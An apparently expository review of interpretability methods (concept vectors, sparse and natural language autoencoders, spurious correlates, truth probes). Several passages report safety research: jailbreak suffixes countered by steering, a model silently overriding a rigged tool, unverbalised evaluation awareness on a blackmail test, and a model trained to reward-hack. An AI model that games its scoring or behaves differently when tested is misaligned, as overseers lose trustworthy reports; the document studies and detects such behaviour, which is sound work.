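Collecting matched examples by hand has limited most studies to a few concepts. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had language models write the examples instead. They paired 1,036 concepts with their opposites and explained each contrast in a sentence or two. One pair contrasts genuine pursuit of a goal with "reward hacking", or exploiting the way success is scored. Two language models then wrote about 2 million stories in five languages and ten genres, at a total cost of roughly $500. Each story had a counterpart with the same setting and characters that expressed the opposite concept. For each pair of concepts, the researchers computed the difference of means in six models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

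They also varied the number of stories. The table gives the range of medians across three models.

| Stories per side | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between two separately computed vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

With eight stories per side, the vector is already a good detector, but a second vector from different stories points 62 to 67 degrees away from it, so good detection doesn't determine the direction. The rough formula given earlier fits these figures well. A cosine of 0.43 at n = 8 implies that k is about 11, which predicts a cosine of 0.92 at n = 128.

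The same reasoning explains how such different vectors can both separate the groups well. If two noisy estimates have a cosine of 0.43 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.66 with the direction they would converge on. Suppose that direction has an AUROC of 0.985 and that stories vary equally in all directions. Each estimate would still score about 0.92, because the gap between the groups along it is two thirds as large and the spread is the same.

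With 500 matched stories per side, two separate vectors agreed at 0.994 to 0.995, so almost no sampling error remained. The direction still changed when a different model wrote the stories. Vectors fitted to one model's stories separated the other model's stories with a median AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998, but the two sets of vectors agreed at only about 0.87. More stories wouldn't close that gap, which presumably reflects how each model portrays the concepts.

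The direction also depends on what the concept is contrasted with. An earlier study of emotions compared each emotion with the average of all the others. Scherbakov and colleagues argue that because most of the others were negative, a "calm" vector made this way mostly separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions. Contrasting calm with anxiety gives a different direction. A label such as "calm detector" is therefore incomplete unless it includes what calm was contrasted with.

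Many of the vectors overlap even with named opposites. In Qwen3-8B, "warmth vs coldness" has a cosine of 0.94 with "empathy vs indifference". Six shared directions account for about two thirds of the squared length of a typical vector, and the strongest of them roughly separates good conduct from bad. In Llama-3.1-8B, "earning trust vs breaking trust" has a cosine of 0.90 with this direction, and "collaboration vs sabotage" has 0.87. About 80% of the squared length of the trust vector therefore lies along a direction that many other concepts share, so a strong reading for broken trust could come from sabotage or other bad behaviour.

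A baseline of the kind Braun recommends also makes the high AUROCs on stories less impressive. Scherbakov and colleagues built a classifier that used only the frequencies of words and two-word phrases in the English stories, and its median AUROC was 0.986. In the pair about admitting or hiding an error, for example, "sorry" occurs in 39 of the 200 stories on one side and in none on the other. The classifier's AUROC was lower for "truthfulness vs lying" (0.83) and "egoism vs altruism" (0.72), which were also among the slowest pairs to settle on a direction.

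The vectors don't seem to depend on just a few distinctive words. When the researchers replaced the 60 most distinctive words in ten of the pairs and recomputed the vectors, eight of the new vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the originals. The lowest similarity was 0.78. The rest of the vocabulary was unchanged, so the test can't rule out that the vectors reflect a broader difference in wording.

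Real text is a harder test than the synthetic stories. For each side of each pair, the researchers ranked 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages by how strongly parts of them matched the vector. Another language model then checked the top 128 in each collection and found that 49% to 54% of these contained a passage clearly expressing the intended concept. Every pair had at least one such example in every model family. This is good evidence that the vectors respond to their concepts outside the synthetic stories.

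However, the test doesn't measure recall or the false-positive rate. The top 128 are one text in a thousand, and nobody checked the rest. If 64 of them are correct, recall is 80% if the collection contains 80 texts with the concept, but only 5% if it contains 1,280. False alarms will be few at such a strict cut-off because the detector flags so few texts. A monitor that had to catch most cases would need a looser cut-off, and the test doesn't measure how many false alarms that would produce.

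Scherbakov and colleagues also added the vectors to the models' activations while the models answered neutral prompts. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, staying on topic and being fluent, and the researchers combined the ratings with a harmonic mean. At the best layer and strength, the average score was between 1.18 and 1.27, depending on the model. Adding the vectors at higher strength made the concept more visible but damaged the text. At the highest strength, 47% of Qwen3-8B's answers became heavily repetitive when the researchers pushed towards the antagonist, and 17% when they pushed towards the concept. For Gemma-2-9B, both figures were below 2%.

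In another experiment, they attacked the models with strings of apparently meaningless characters, optimised to make a model comply with harmful requests. Pushing Qwen3-8B towards the safe side of five related pairs cut the average harmfulness of its answers from 0.53 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random directions of the same strength reduced it only to 0.38. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where harmfulness fell from 0.34 to 0.20, compared with 0.33 for random directions. The vectors made almost no difference in Gemma, where the attack had rarely worked even without them.

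## Features found without labels

A probe can find only a concept that someone has thought of and labelled. To find features without labels, researchers record a layer's activations on a large amount of ordinary text and train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break each activation vector into a few reusable parts. They then work out what each part responds to. The method assumes superposition, so the full set of parts can far outnumber the layer's neurons.

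### How a sparse autoencoder works

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model of the time. They used the residual stream halfway through the model. For each token, the encoder takes the activation vector x and computes one number per feature:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the direction that reads feature i, and bᵢ is a constant that shifts its threshold. The decoder has a second vector dᵢ for each feature. It tries to rebuild x by adding up these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation:

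x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

where c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all these vectors and constants to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and pushes most activations to exactly zero. The factor |dᵢ|, the length of the decoder vector, prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder vector to compensate. Some later designs drop the penalty and instead keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

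Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features in the larger dictionaries were inactive. In the largest, about 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million in use.

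As with neurons, a person or a language model usually names a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead trains a language model to write a label from the feature's decoder vector alone.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and nearly all of its strongest activations occur on references to it. The feature also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers trained the dictionary only on text.

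Templeton and colleagues measured the specificity of the Golden Gate Bridge feature by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of its activations from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations matched the label very well. Weaker ones also occurred on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the median text that activates the feature is "irrelevant" to the bridge on the same scale.

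Both descriptions are correct, because strong activations are a small share of the total. Templeton and colleagues reply that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and that very weak ones may mean little. That is a reasonable defence of the name, but using the feature as a detector would require a high threshold, and the rating doesn't show how many references to the bridge would then be missed. *Scaling Monosemanticity* offers only a basic check of recall. In each of several languages, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge.

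The researchers chose this feature because its meaning was simple. For a fairer comparison, they scored 100 random features and 100 random neurons by how well a written description predicted their activations, and the features scored significantly higher. For 82% of the features examined, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most features weren't just copies of neurons.

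### Where the dictionary departs from human categories

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept gets a feature depends largely on how often it appears in the text used to train the dictionary, not on how much people care about it. By their estimate, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion working features. A dictionary may still capture a concept that lacks its own feature, since broader features such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" can together identify New York City.

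Common concepts have the opposite problem, which researchers call splitting. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, each covering a narrower subject. Someone who wants to detect San Francisco with the largest dictionary has to find all eleven, since any one alone would have low recall. People can choose how finely to divide a concept for a given purpose, but here the division depends on the size of the dictionary.

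Features can also depart from human concepts in a less obvious way, called absorption. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found it by testing dictionaries on an unambiguous concept, the first letter of a word. One feature in a dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect words that start with S. It activated on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word activated instead.

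The sparsity penalty rewards this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a vector s and everything else about the word "short" by a vector t, where both have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation vector for "short" is then s + t. A dictionary that matches the human description has one feature for s and one for t. Both are active on "short", so the penalty is

λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

Alternatively, the "short" feature can have the decoder vector s + t, while the encoder keeps the "starts with S" feature off for this word. The reconstruction is still perfect, but only one feature is active, and the length of its decoder vector is √2. The penalty is now

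λ√2 ≈ 1.41λ

Nothing changes for "snake" or "seven", so the second dictionary has the lower loss. It also does better under a rule that limits the number of active features. But it has this advantage only because "short" always starts with S. If t sometimes appeared without s, the combined vector would add s where it didn't belong.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features, one active in 25% of samples and the others in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the common feature, the autoencoder's learned version of the rare feature absorbed the common feature's direction.

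In Gemma-2-2B, the decoder vector for the "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe had found for "starts with S". That was about a fifth of the cosine for the main "starts with S" feature, but the "short" feature activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction. Removing the component along that direction from the "short" vector eliminated the feature's effect on the model's choice of first letter. The model therefore still had the first-letter information when the "starts with S" feature was off.

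Absorption occurred in every dictionary Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds released by other researchers, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. Dictionaries with few active features tended to have first-letter features that were precise but missed many words. With many active features, they tended to catch more of the words but with less precision. None identified first letters as well as a linear probe. *Tree SAE* (2026) is one of several later designs meant to learn the hierarchy of features directly.

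Many human concepts form the kind of hierarchy that causes absorption. For example, every forged invoice is a deception. A "deception" feature could have convincing top examples and still fail to activate on forged invoices if the dictionary had a separate feature for those. Reading more of the passages that activate the "deception" feature would not reveal this failure.

### Tests against simpler methods

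By 2025, researchers were asking whether dictionaries did anything useful that methods that needed less compute couldn't. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they chose up to 128 dictionary features whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe only on those. The other methods, including logistic regression, used the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B.

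They expected dictionaries to help most when data were poor, because a probe restricted to meaningful features should have fewer accidental patterns to fit. So they also tested the methods with as few as two training examples, with unbalanced classes, with wrong labels, and with test data that differed from the training data.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding dictionary probes to the available methods improves the final test score. They chose the method for each task by its score on validation data, because choosing by test score would favour whichever method had the most versions. With plenty of balanced data, they selected a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding dictionary probes also gave no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or classes were unbalanced. With wrong labels or changed test data, validation scores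 would be misleading, so the researchers compared the methods directly, and logistic regression did better on average. Overall, dictionary probes beat the alternatives on 2.2% of tasks.

An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for dictionaries on one dataset. It used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, dictionary probes won 19.6% of the time. That figure fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to use every token.

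A feature can fail in another language without its label showing this. A feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC was 0.64, and it didn't activate on the French phrase at all. Some features do work across languages, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result the same year on a task closer to real monitoring. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on kinds of jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, and dictionary probes did worse. Because of this and parallel work, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

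These comparisons put dictionaries at a disadvantage. A linear probe can use any direction in the layer, while a dictionary probe can use only the features found in training and loses whatever the reconstruction leaves out. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features, if known, might give a probe only a mild advantage. The results are strong evidence against using dictionaries to detect concepts that have labels, but weaker evidence that the features don't correspond to anything in the model.

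In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random, and the features got interpretability scores similar to those from trained transformers. As with the untrained network that Hewitt and Liang probed, the activations still identify each word, so an autoencoder can find features for particular words and get sensible labels for them. A high score therefore shows that a feature responds to something recognisable, but this may be a property of the text rather than something the model learned.

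Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each 100-dimensional vector combined about 20 of 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. Many different sets of features can evidently rebuild the same data about equally well.

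They then trained dictionaries on real language models while keeping one part of each dictionary at or near random values. One version had fixed random decoder vectors, another had fixed random encoder vectors, and a third let the decoder vectors move only slightly from random starting points. The table compares these baselines with fully trained dictionaries.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
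|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version, which produced the best reconstruction and editing scores in the right-hand column, is less random than it sounds because its dictionary can still learn a great deal. Its decoder vectors had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so they could turn by up to 37 degrees. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, a turn of that size can bring a vector to a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any chosen direction, compared with about 0.02 by chance. With completely fixed decoder vectors, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6.

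The concept-detection test is more troubling. At one sparsity setting, even a dictionary with completely fixed random decoder vectors scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. They present the result as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders, since a new design that clearly beat these baselines would have stronger evidence in its favour.

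Newer designs haven't yet clearly improved probing scores. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight, published between October 2023 and December 2024, and found a slight upward trend that wasn't statistically significant.

### Concepts nobody thought to label

Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that many of these tests use dictionaries for the wrong job. Detecting harmful intent, or steering a model towards a chosen topic as in the benchmark AxBench, starts from a concept that someone has already named. If labels exist, a method that uses them will usually do better than a dictionary. Peng and colleagues consider dictionaries useful for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for, which a probe can't do.

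One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary activated on a misspelt variable name in Python code and on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also activated on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code. When they forced it to a high value, the model wrote an error message for code that had no bug. Someone compiling a list of concepts might have included typos or crashes without thinking of a single category for errors in code.

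Kantamneni and colleagues found that a dictionary feature that responds to ungrammatical text disagreed with many of the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. On inspection, the feature was often right. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. However, the researchers later found that logistic regression trained on the original labels revealed the same kind of mistakes. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which promising results for dictionaries disappeared once the researchers had looked hard for a good alternative.

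The defence still seems right about the limits of labels, since nobody can fit a probe to a concept they haven't thought of. Even a feature with poor recall can suggest such a concept, and people can then collect examples and train a better detector. But the suggestions are incomplete and biased towards common concepts. A readable label also needs checking, given how well the partly random dictionaries scored.

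### Describing an activation in words

A dictionary can explain an activation only as a weighted list of its own entries. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced that list with ordinary text. Their method, which Anthropic published in May 2026, uses two networks made from the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector, inserted into its prompt in place of a word's vector, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and has to work out the original vector. For an activation h and a description z, the loss is

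|h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's guess. As in a sparse autoencoder, the measure of success is how much of the activation survives the round trip.

Two plain copies of the model can't do this, because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. So the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise text snippets, focusing on what a language model would need to predict the next words. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this training, the pair recovered about 30% to 40% of the variance.

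They then trained the two networks together. The verbaliser wrote descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to produce those that led to more accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor learned to predict the true activations from the same descriptions. A penalty on the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point helped keep the text readable. By the end of training, the activations reconstructed from the descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals.

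Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model wrote anything in it, and often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

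In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. An independent method that traces causes through dictionary features supported this explanation. References to deception appeared only at the reported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive.

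The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 represented a test as a test without saying so. They sampled 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description for any of them referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, no response mentioned being tested. In ordinary coding sessions, 2 out of 50 counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate. But the percentages depend on how many tokens are sampled, and on one test, which gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the method found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it.

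In a separate exercise, an AI agent had to find the cause of strange behavior in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The agent could identify the cause with natural language autoencoders, without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had features for individual symptoms, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the link between them, which was that the model had learned that such quirks exploited flaws in how its training scored answers.

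The verbaliser's descriptions can be fluent but false. Given text about Korean historical records, it named a source, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Nobody can check claims about the model's unspoken reasoning against the input text, as the researchers did with these claims, so they looked for independent evidence in each case.

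The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. If an activation indicates only that a conversation is about medieval Korea, the verbaliser can guess the name of a king. A linear probe has much less capacity to add information in this way.

Training the two networks together also risks letting them develop a shared code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested this in artificial settings where the correct description was known, and pairs of networks consistently developed false wording that the reconstruction relied on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden codes in their own models, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction. But that test could miss wording that is consistently false. If the verbaliser always wrote "horse" for activations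 about lions, the French version would still mention a horse, so the reconstruction could still work.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims by adding a reward for statements that a language model could verify from the text. They used it only for the last 50 training steps, because descriptions became vague and hedged when they used it throughout. They also showed that descriptions can contain information missing from the model's answers. Qwen3-8B usually identified an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the essay itself.

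All the measures improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at mentioning plausible methods for solving a maths problem and at revealing when a book was written. Details that matter to a person may contribute little to rebuilding the vector.

A natural language autoencoder uses about 500 tokens of text to describe each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that lightly retrained versions of a model can often share the original's autoencoder, which saves training a new one.

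Describing activations in English also makes it harder to notice when they don't fit human concepts. If a dictionary feature fits no human category, it can look odd to someone reading the passages that activate it. A verbaliser can only produce words, so it describes every activation in human concepts, whether or not they fit. The 20% to 40% of the variance that the descriptions fail to recover may include information that has no good English description, as well as details the verbaliser left out.

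## Detectors that track a correlate of the concept

A feature can have a convincing label and still respond to something else. With a probe, the cause is often the labelled examples, which identify the inputs that contain the concept but not the properties that make it up. Suppose every photograph labelled "horse" shows grass and no other photograph does. The labels for "horse" and "grass" are then identical, so a horse detector and a grass detector have the same loss. A probe will rely more on whichever of the two changes the activations more.

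Grass is a spurious correlate here, meaning something that often accompanies a concept but isn't part of it. Even an imperfect correlate can cause errors. Suppose 90% of horse photographs show grass, and so do 20% of the others. A classifier that uses only grass then has a balanced accuracy of 85%. Unless the evidence about the horse itself is conclusive, the best classifier for this collection uses both that evidence and grass. If half the photographs show horses and the two kinds of evidence are independent within each group, grass multiplies the odds of a horse by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and its absence multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, or 1/8. For a photograph of a horse on a beach, the odds are therefore eight to one against a horse before the classifier considers the evidence about the horse itself. More photographs of the same kind wouldn't change this, because it is the correct inference for that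 collection.

Text collections have the same problem. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) examined data in which people had read a sentence and written others that followed from it or contradicted it. The phrase "nobody is" occurred only in the contradictions, probably because the easiest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. A probe for contradiction could score well on these data by detecting "nobody".

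### Probes trained on false positives

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from such correlates. They used a late layer of ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden, the set of outlined images used in Network Dissection. For "horse", they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then ran it on more images without horses until it had wrongly flagged 50 of them, and trained a second probe to separate these false positives from the original 50 images without horses. The second probe never saw a horse in training, but it could still learn whatever had misled the first probe, such as pasture.

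The first kind of probe averaged 81% accuracy and the second kind 74% on new images, half of which showed the concept. The mean cosine between the two directions was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room. When the researchers subtracted the shared component from the "car" direction, synthetic images optimised to match it contained much less road and vegetation.

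The comparison probably overstates the role of the background. The researchers chose the second probe's positive examples for their high scores on the first direction, so the two directions would tend to agree whatever caused those scores. Some false positives may also resemble the concept itself, as a cow resembles a horse. The probes did capture something about their concepts. Moving ResNet-50's activations along the "dog" direction raised its scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, versus around half the time for most other classes.

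A more direct test is to change the background. The researchers replaced everything around the object with a random image that didn't contain the concept, and called accuracy on these pictures "hard accuracy". They also tried two remedies. One trains the direction to give high scores at positions inside the object's outline and low scores outside it. The other is a translation-invariant probe, which has one weight per unit and applies it at every position. An ordinary probe has a separate weight for every unit at every position, so it can learn that something in an upper corner predicts "building". Several probes did so, perhaps because sky in the corner suggests an outdoor scene.

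| Probe | Ordinary accuracy | Hard accuracy | Positive evidence inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Logistic regression, translation-invariant | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Fitted to outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Fitted to outlines, translation-invariant | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Average of both directions, translation-invariant | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

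Both remedies helped, but the best hard accuracy was still only 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the drop may come from the unnatural look of the edited pictures. Fitting to outlines also lowered ordinary accuracy, since background cues help with typical photographs. Averaging the two directions avoided this loss and kept much of the gain in hard accuracy.

More training examples improved the accuracy of logistic regression but not the difference of means. If 99 of 100 horse photographs show grass, the one without grass barely changes the average, but logistic regression can adjust its boundary to fit it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that looking at a probe's top-scoring images was a relatively poor way to notice a correlate, which makes sense because a typical top image for "horse" contains both the horse and the grass.

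### Texture and shape

A detector can also rely on one aspect of an object's appearance and neglect the rest. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this with images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They counted how often a network's answer matched each cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

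When shown images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people favored shape about 96% of the time and ResNet-50 about 22%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a preference for texture on 70% to 80% of trials as typical of standard networks. A "cat" probe trained on such a network may largely detect fur, so it could miss a line drawing of a cat and flag a fur coat.

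Some later models are much closer to people. In 2023, a Google vision model with 22 billion parameters reached a shape bias of 87%. Models that combine vision and language tend to favour shape more than purely visual ones, and in a 2024 study by Paul Gavrikov and colleagues, changing only the wording of the prompt moved one such model's shape bias between 49% and 72%. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) also obtained more shape-based networks, by imitating how human vision develops. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard vision encoders still relied mainly on texture, while those trained with guidance from language shifted markedly towards shape.

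A high shape bias is weaker evidence of human-like vision than it seems. The formula ignores answers that match neither cue, so a model that names the shape in 18 images out of 100, the texture in 2 and something else in 80 scores 90%. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also shows test images in which the supposed texture includes outlines of the object it came from, so an answer counted as "texture" could depend on shape. *Visual Anagrams* removed the conflicting texture from the background and left it on the object, which raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled images had. That training may therefore have taught networks mainly to ignore background texture, without making them better at recognising shapes.

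### Predictive patterns that people don't perceive

Unlike grass and fur, some patterns that networks use are invisible to people even when someone points them out. In the same paper that compared neurons with random directions, Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small to notice can make a network misclassify a photograph. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues asked whether such changes exploit a malfunction or a pattern that predicts the label. They took training photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and chose a new category at random for each one. They altered each photograph slightly until a network put it in the new category, then gave it that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the labels looked random to a person. But a new network trained on these pictures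 classified 63% of unaltered photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

The new network must have learned from the tiny alterations, and the patterns it learned must also occur in ordinary photographs. In a second version, the researchers replaced each label with the next category on CIFAR-10's list, so every cat became a "deer" and every dog became a "frog". Visible shapes then consistently predicted the wrong category, but the network still classified about 44% of ordinary photographs correctly. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) notes that this shows networks can learn the hidden patterns even when visible features point to a different category.

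These patterns are called non-robust features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) defines a useful feature as a function of the image that correlates with a class. The feature is robust if the correlation survives a small adversarial change to the image, and non-robust if the change makes the feature correlate with a different class. Non-robust features generally look like noise when isolated and displayed as images.

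Non-robust patterns limit how closely a network's features can match human concepts. Grass stops predicting "horse" once the training photographs include enough horses on beaches, but non-robust patterns can keep predicting the label across ordinary photographs of every kind, so collecting more photographs won't remove the incentive to use these patterns. A "dog" direction can therefore combine ears and fur with nameless patterns that people choosing difficult test cases wouldn't think to vary. Training on adversarial examples reduces the network's dependence on non-robust patterns but usually lowers its ordinary accuracy somewhat.

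Researchers still dispute how much of the problem these features explain. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples don't use them and are better described as bugs. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), a 2023 study found that non-robust features help only networks trained with labels, so networks trained in other ways may depend on them less. *Natural Jammers* also finds unaltered photographs on which adversarially trained networks outperform standard ones. It traces the standard networks' errors to non-robust features, so these features can cause errors even without a deliberate attack.

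### Truth and negation

Researchers have studied the correlates of truth in language models more closely than those of any other abstract concept. Simple statements are easy to label as true or false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that true statements tend to occur alongside other true ones, so distinguishing them from false ones helps a model predict later text. When they trained a one-layer model on artificial data with this property, it first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true statements from false ones along a direction.

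A direction that separates true from false statements in one dataset may track something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on three late layers of LLaMA-30B, using statements about several topics. The probes classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on the negated facts rose to 53% to 60% when the training data included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies.

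Scores below 50% are informative, because a probe that had learned nothing relevant would be right about half the time. The probe may score this low because it detects whether the things in a statement are closely associated.

| Statement | Closely associated? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | No | Yes |

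A perfect detector of association would have an AUROC of 1 on the first two kinds of statement and 0 on the last two. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports almost exactly this pattern in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe began to handle negation. At layer 7, a direction that reverses with negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with 10% for a direction that doesn't reverse. The two were equal at layer 12, and after that the direction that doesn't reverse accounted for more.

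The main reply to Levinstein and Herrmann is that better data and more capable models largely solve the problem. *The Geometry of Truth* used negated statements to separate truth from probability. The probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave to statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with their truth, but for the negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is still a likely word after "Paris is not in". A single direction that works on both sets can't simply be measuring probability.

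Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones about the same six topics. The probes failed on every topic with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low standard. A control with random weights was more convincing. On statements about animals, probes on an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 and those on the trained model reached 1.0, so the distinction came from the trained model, not from the probes.

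In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that probes could decode the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in six base models and their post-trained versions. Several of the base models didn't use this information in their answers until post-training corrected them. Earlier failures on negation now seem to come from particular probes, layers and older models, rather than from the information being missing.

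### Truth on new kinds of statement

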